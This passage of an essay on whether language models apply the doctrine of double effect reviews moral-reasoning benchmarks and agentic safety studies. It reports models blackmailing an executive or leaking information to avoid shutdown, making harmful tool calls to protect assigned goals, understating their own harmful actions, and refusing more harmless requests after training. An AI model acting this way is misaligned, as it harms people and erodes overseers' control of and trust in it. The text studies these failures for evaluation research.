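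The best reply is that training can teach models something that carries over to situations unlike the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models in several ways. Training directly on cases resembling a test of misbehaviour improved scores on that test but not in separate audits, as Millière would predict. But training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task from acting.

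Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, adapted this approach to small open models. They used Claude Opus 5 to write about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution. Some were conversations in which an assistant gave advice about a difficult situation, and others were stories about a well-behaved AI. None contained a harmful request or an attempt to get round a model's safeguards. They trained a small set of additional weights on these documents and another set on similar documents about careful work, which had no moral content. Subtracting the second set of weights from the first removed effects unrelated to the constitution, such as those of the documents' format.

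In the main tests, on a 4-billion-parameter model, the remaining weights made the model about 30 percentage points more resistant to misuse attempts spread over several turns of conversation. In simulated office tasks, the weights almost eliminated cases in which the model leaked embarrassing information to achieve a goal or avoid being shut down. Learned refusals of particular prompts would not explain this, because the training didn't contain such prompts.

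The weights based on the constitution also made the model refuse more harmless requests, as one would expect if it had become more reluctant in general. Lowet and Kurzeja also tested a cruder method, refusal steering, which pushes the model's internal activations in the direction that distinguishes requests it refuses from requests it answers. Both methods increased refusals of harmless requests by a similar amount, between 10 and 18 points, but the weights were more than three times as effective against the longer misuse attempts. So the model seems to have become more reluctant, but also to have learned something more discriminating than a tendency to refuse.

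This is a serious problem for the claim that training can only shape responses to specific prompts. It does less to answer Millière's point about deliberation, because a model can become harder to manipulate without getting better at working out which norm matters more. Increasing the strength of the added weights made the model safer but also less willing to answer harmless questions. Somebody who understood why certain requests are harmful could refuse them without also refusing as many harmless ones.

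One could also question whether deliberation is the right standard. Most people in Cushman, Young and Hauser's experiment judged harm as a means more severely than harm as a side effect but could not explain why. A model might likewise respond to the distinction without reasoning from a principle. But Millière's argument is about cases where someone exploits a conflict between norms, and a person with good intuitions can still be talked out of them. If an adviser keeps redescribing the organ plan as "redirecting the supply", it helps to be able to ask whether the plan would still work if the man survived.

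## Whether stated reasons match decisions and conduct

A model seems to follow double effect when its answer considers whether a plan to take a man's organs would still work if he survived. But the model may have rejected the plan because the request sounded violent, and added this test afterwards. Models are trained on a great deal of moral philosophy, so they can easily cite the principle. Researchers can test whether a stated reason guides a model by checking whether the reason predicts the model's choices, and whether those choices change when the reason no longer applies.

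### Reasons before and after a decision

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, collected models' reasons with a framework called MoralLens. They wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail, the car is about to kill one of two groups, and the model must choose which group to save. Each group has one to five people, who may differ in age, gender, fitness or social status.

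Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the stated reasons into 16 types. Eight types are consequentialist (based on outcomes), such as saving the most lives, and eight are deontological (based on duties), such as treating everyone as equal. Samway and colleagues subtracted the deontological share from the consequentialist share, so the gap is +1 if every reason is consequentialist and −1 if every reason is deontological. They also scored how strongly models favoured the larger group when the groups differed in size, from 0 (always the smaller) to 1 (always the larger).

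| Order | Gap in reasons | Preference for the larger group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons, then decision | +0.05 | 0.79 |
| Decision, then reasons | +0.23 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning before a decision tends to favour duty-based principles. The average gap of +0.05 doesn't quite support this, because it means outcome-based reasons were still slightly ahead. But models did give relatively more duty-based reasons before deciding and more outcome-based reasons afterwards.

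Models that reasoned before choosing saved the larger group more often, although fewer of their reasons were about outcomes. The way the reasons were classified may explain some of this mismatch. Treating everyone as equal counts as a deontological reason, but models that often cited it also tended to save more people. Rewarding someone's past contributions to society counts as a consequentialist reason, even though those contributions stay the same whoever dies.

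Reasons given beforehand also correlated more strongly with decisions than reasons given afterwards. Samway and colleagues suggest that the later explanations may be rationalisations, but acknowledge that they can't establish causation. Because their correlations compare whole models, they show that models that often mention the number of lives tend to save the larger group, but not that mentioning it led to any particular decision. The two prompts also differed in wording. When asked for a decision followed by a "scratchpad", models usually wrote the scratchpad first, so the researchers renamed it "reasoning" in the decision-first prompt.

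Models gave more duty-based reasons when the two groups were the same size and more outcome-based reasons when the sizes differed. This shift was larger in more capable models. It could be consistent, since models can't choose between groups of equal size by counting lives.

None of the 16 types distinguishes harm as a means from harm as a side effect. If a model explained that it would not use one person's death to save others, the classifier would have to choose "other" or a label that fits badly. Every death in the dilemmas is also a side effect, because the deaths of the group the car hits do nothing to save the other group. So even a perfect match between reasons and decisions would not show that a model applies double effect. Researchers could add a type for this distinction, along with cases in which one pedestrian's body would stop the car before it reached five others.

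### Scoring the reasoning against expert criteria

*MoReBench* (2025) scores a model's reasoning rather than its verdict. It contains 1,000 dilemmas in which the model either advises a person or acts itself. A team of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid, with about 23 for each dilemma. Each criterion has a weight between −3 and +3, and another model checks which ones the reasoning meets. To check that the criteria didn't favour one verdict, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55.

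The researchers scored the thinking traces of 14 models, which are the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. On average, the traces satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing moral considerations against one another. (The paper's text gives lower averages, but these are the ones that match its results for individual models.)

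One would expect this from models that have learned to avoid harm but not how to weigh it. But the comparison may exaggerate the difference, because a criterion with a negative weight counts as satisfied if the reasoning leaves something out. A blank response would satisfy every such criterion.

In a separate set of 150 dilemmas, models had to reason within one of five moral theories. They averaged 65.9% on Kantian deontology and 64.8% on Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58.0% on Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7% on David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on mutually beneficial agreement. The fifth theory was Scanlon's contractualism. Individual models differed widely, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 27.9% on virtue ethics and Qwen3-235B scoring 74.7%.

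Double effect is not one of the five theories. Kantian deontology is probably the closest, since it forbids treating people merely as means. But models scored almost as well on utilitarianism, which has no such rule. Being able to reason within a theory on request doesn't show which theory, if any, guides a model when nobody names one.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that *MoReBench* underestimates models. They gave models the experts' task of writing criteria for a dilemma, then measured how much of the human criteria the models' lists captured. The table compares this with the models' scores when they analysed the same 100 dilemmas in their own words:

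| Model | Human criteria captured by the model's list | Score for its own analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar also blame the experts' criteria for some of the low scores. They found that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general, and that rewriting those rubrics raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

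This is a good defence of what models know, but the gap between the two columns makes it hard to tell whether they use that knowledge. The list from Mistral 7B, a small and old model, captured nearly as much as the list from Claude Opus 4.6. A model could include "the plan depends on the man's death" in its list of considerations and then ignore it when judging the plan. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations and organising them into a sound answer are different tasks.

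### Right answers without moral reasoning

Haas and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguish moral performance from moral competence in their 2026 *Nature* paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, but it is competent only if it bases them on morally relevant considerations.

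*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three difficulties that Haas and colleagues raise. The first, the *facsimile problem*, is that a model may reproduce patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the case. The second is that moral judgement depends on many interacting considerations, which a model has to separate from irrelevant details. The third is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable view of its own.

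According to UAB, Haas and colleagues propose adversarial questions that models can't have seen before. Their example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want researchers to repeat each scenario in different wordings and formats, because models have given opposite answers to multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. They say researchers should also vary the details of each scenario, changing some that matter morally and some that don't. For example, planning a surprise party usually makes it more acceptable to lie to one's spouse, but the day of the week makes no difference. Finally, they suggest a global effort to develop culturally specific tests.

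Researchers can change both kinds of detail to test whether a model's verdict responds to relevant details and stays the same when irrelevant ones change. If the verdict depends on whether the engineer needs the man's organs but not on the day of the power cut, and this holds across many new stories, mere imitation becomes a less plausible explanation. The model could still be responding to some other feature of the organ cases, so the stories should differ in as many other ways as possible.

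Researchers also need a reliable way to tell which considerations a model has identified. MoralLens and *MoReBench* both use another model for this, which assumes that the grading model can recognise moral considerations. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) calls this an "acute bootstrapping problem". It proposes checking whether a model identifies the same moral features when only irrelevant details change. Researchers then don't have to decide whether each answer is correct, but a model that always missed the role of the man's death would pass this check.

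### Whether a model can intend a harm

When a model acts, double effect depends on what the model itself intends. Sorin and colleagues noted that nobody had defined intent for an AI system. Under one possible functional definition, a system intends a harm if its plan depends on that harm, whatever the system is made of. Researchers can then apply the adjustment test, which is based on Bratman's account of human intention.

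Suppose a model controls the electricity grid and is about to cut off the street where the man on the ventilator lives. Researchers don't know whether it wants his organs or only the electricity, but they can rerun the case with different facts:

| Change | If the model wants the organs | If the model wants the electricity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The five patients no longer need the power cut, because other organs or a spare generator have arrived | It leaves the power on | It leaves the power on |
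| The man gets a battery and will survive the power cut | It disables the battery or looks for another plan | It cuts the power as planned |

The first change makes the harm unnecessary. If the model then leaves the man alone, his death was not an end in itself. But a model that had treated his death as a means and one that had treated it as a side effect would both leave the power on, so the battery is needed to distinguish between them.

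One objection is that this definition credits models with too much. A chess program may sacrifice a knight to win a queen, but keep the knight when it can take the queen without losing it. On the functional account the program intends the sacrifice, but few people would say it has the kind of purpose we blame people for. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly argues that current models lack moral competence if that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Quinn objected to agents who presume that other people are available for their purposes, but a model might not presume anything about people.

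The objection seems right about blame. But anyone deciding whether a model should run the grid needs to know whether its plans depend on people's deaths, and the functional test can be used to check this without showing that the model is a moral agent.

A more practical difficulty is that a model's choices may be unstable. If a model disables the battery under one wording and ignores it under another, it may have no settled plan to discover. Researchers should therefore test each change many times, in several wordings, and report how often the model adjusts its plan. Asking the model what it intended would be less reliable, since models' answers about intention can depend on how bad the result is (the Knobe effect).

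### Harming others to protect a goal

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) studied cases in which harm is the means to a goal. They tested one older model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 252 conflicts that paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms. In each conflict, the model could protect its assigned goal only by causing harm. Earlier safety tests had produced similar conflicts, such as one in which a model blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced.

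The researchers first measured how strongly the model favoured the harmful option when it had to answer with a single label. Separately, it compared the goals with one another and the harms with one another, which gave each goal *i* an importance score Gᵢ and each harm *j* a severity score Hⱼ. They then used these scores to predict Dᵢⱼ, the strength of the preference for doing harm *j* to protect goal *i*:

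Dᵢⱼ ≈ α + β₁Gᵢ − β₂Hⱼ

The researchers estimated the constants α, β₁ and β₂ from the data. The equation explained 56% of the variation in conflicts they had left out of the estimate, compared with 23% using only the goals and 30% using only the harms. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm raised the share explained to only 59%.

The model seems largely to weigh the importance of the goal against the severity of the harm. If it treated some harms as absolutely forbidden, a more important goal should not make those harms more acceptable to it. The results look closer to a non-absolutist view, although the equation leaves enough unexplained that the model could still forbid a few harms absolutely.

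Jaipersaud and Creager also examined whether the model's conduct matched its choices. They inserted either the harmful choice or the refusal into the transcript as the model's own answer, then asked it to act by calling a software tool. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful choice and 3% of the time after the refusal. This shows that the model acts on a choice already in its transcript, even one the researchers wrote.

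The match was much worse when the model answered in different formats without first committing itself. The researchers put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional stories and kept the facts the same:

| How the model answered | Rate of harmful choices |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing one of two labels | 37.5% |
| Describing its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Calling a tool | 73.8% |

The model's descriptions of what it would do understated its rate of harmful tool calls by 26 points. The post-training study found a gap between judging and acting, but here the model chose its own action every time and only the format changed.

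In a simulated mailbox, the model took the harmful action in 45.3% of runs when the prompt stated that nothing else would protect the goal. The rate was 25.4% when the model had to work this out from open messages, and 2.8% when it also had to find the messages. In that last condition, only about 13% of runs ended in a refusal. In 84%, the model neither refused nor took the harmful action.

The 25.4% figure is the most suggestive result about intention. Nobody had told the model that the harmful action would protect its goal, so it appears to have chosen the action as a means of doing so. But in every conflict the harmful action is necessary to protect the goal, so the study doesn't show whether the model would avoid harming people if its goal were already safe.

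A plan can require an action without requiring the harm that the action causes. A blackmailer needs the executive to give in, but doesn't need the executive to suffer. Quinn's account still treats this as direct agency, but on a strict reading the suffering may be a side effect. To find out whether a model's plan depended on a harm, researchers would have to adapt the battery test to that harm.

### Paying to avoid killing animals

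*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) studied harm that doesn't help achieve the goal. In the game, a model controls two tractors that collect corn. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it without penalty or swerve around it, which usually uses 2 units of fuel. In a sample prompt, a tractor starts with 208 units. The tractors have enough fuel to finish the harvest without hitting anything.

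Under the failure test, the animals' deaths are side effects, because the tractor would reach the corn just as well if the animals ran away. The pasture also contains rocks, which damage the tractor, and hay bales, which don't. A model that hits rocks may not understand the game, and one that avoids hay bales as carefully as pigs may just be cautious about obstacles in general.

Each model played 30 shifts with a briefing that listed its morality as one of three things on which its team would be scored, without defining "moral". Most also played with a neutral briefing that left this out. These are the percentages of encounters in which they drove on:

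| Model | Animals, morality briefing | Animals, neutral briefing | Hay bales, morality briefing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.4% | 91.0% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | not comparable | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
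| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99% |

All nine models avoided almost every rock, so they understood the choice. GPT-5.6 Terra killed only three animals when given the morality briefing and still harvested the most corn, which suggests that sparing animals did little to reduce the harvest.

The high kill rates fail the proportionality condition, since saving 2 units of fuel is a poor reason to kill a pig. Some models drove over animals even when the detour used no extra fuel, as was the case for about 22% of detours. Those deaths are unjustified if an animal's life has any weight.

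Some models responded to the cost of avoiding harm. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when swerving cost 1 unit and 38.7% when it cost 8. One would expect an increase from a model that weighs costs against harm, but it doesn't show that the model gave animals enough weight. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that models may partly have been protecting the farmer's property.

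The models' reasons changed with the briefing. Under the morality briefing, Claude Haiku 4.5 described a pig as "a living creature" and accepted a loss to avoid it. In the same situation under the neutral briefing, it called the pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free" and drove on. Each reason fits what the model did in that case, but the pig was a living creature under both briefings, so the first reason applied in both cases.

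Reasoning reduced killing when the briefing mentioned morality. Turning reasoning off under that briefing raised Haiku's kill rate from 4.5% to 94.3% and GPT-5-mini's from 5.4% to 60.9%. Under the neutral briefing, the rates were already above 90%, and turning reasoning off raised them by no more than about 7 points. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped these models apply a criterion in the prompt, much as it moved GPT-OSS-20B towards a written rule, but it did not lead them to spare animals when the briefing did not mention morality.

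The effect of the moral instruction also depended on the rest of the prompt. The standard briefing included four points about how to drive the tractor, none of which mentioned animals. Removing them cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's kill rate from 39% to 4% and Sonnet 5's from 18% to 3%. Replacing them with irrelevant text of the same length gave the same low rates, so prompt length didn't explain the difference. With the driving instructions included, Gemini cited the rule about flattening things in 61% of its kills and morality in 18%. Without them, it reasoned more like a moral agent and usually swerved. Its stated reasons were therefore informative about its conduct, but the driving instructions changed both.

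### Why the two studies cannot be compared directly

Qwen's 73.8% rate of harmful tool calls and Haiku's 4.5% kill rate are not comparable enough to show that models give less weight to harm as a means. The studies tested different models, and one includes threats to human life while the other concerns animals. Refusing meant giving up Qwen's assigned goal, whereas swerving the tractor usually used only a little extra fuel. Brazilek and colleagues also told their models that morality would count. When they used a neutral briefing instead, Haiku's kill rate rose to 98.4%.

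A fair comparison would use the same model, the same victims and the same benefit. A small change to HarvestBench could make this possible. In one version, driving over a pig would save 2 units of fuel compared with going round it. In the other, the two routes would be equally long, but the farm would give the tractor 2 units of fuel for each pig it killed. The model would gain the same amount by driving on in both versions, but only in the second would the gain depend on the pig's death. If the pig ran away at the last moment, the tractor would still save fuel in the first version but would get none in the second.

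A model that applies double effect should be less willing to drive on when it is paid for a pig's death than when the death is only a side effect. Researchers could also ask for its reasons before each choice. If the model spares more pigs when it is paid for their deaths but never mentions that the payment depends on killing them, its conduct is sensitive to the distinction but its stated reasons don't explain why. If it mentions this every time but drives on just as often, it has recognised the distinction without acting on it.
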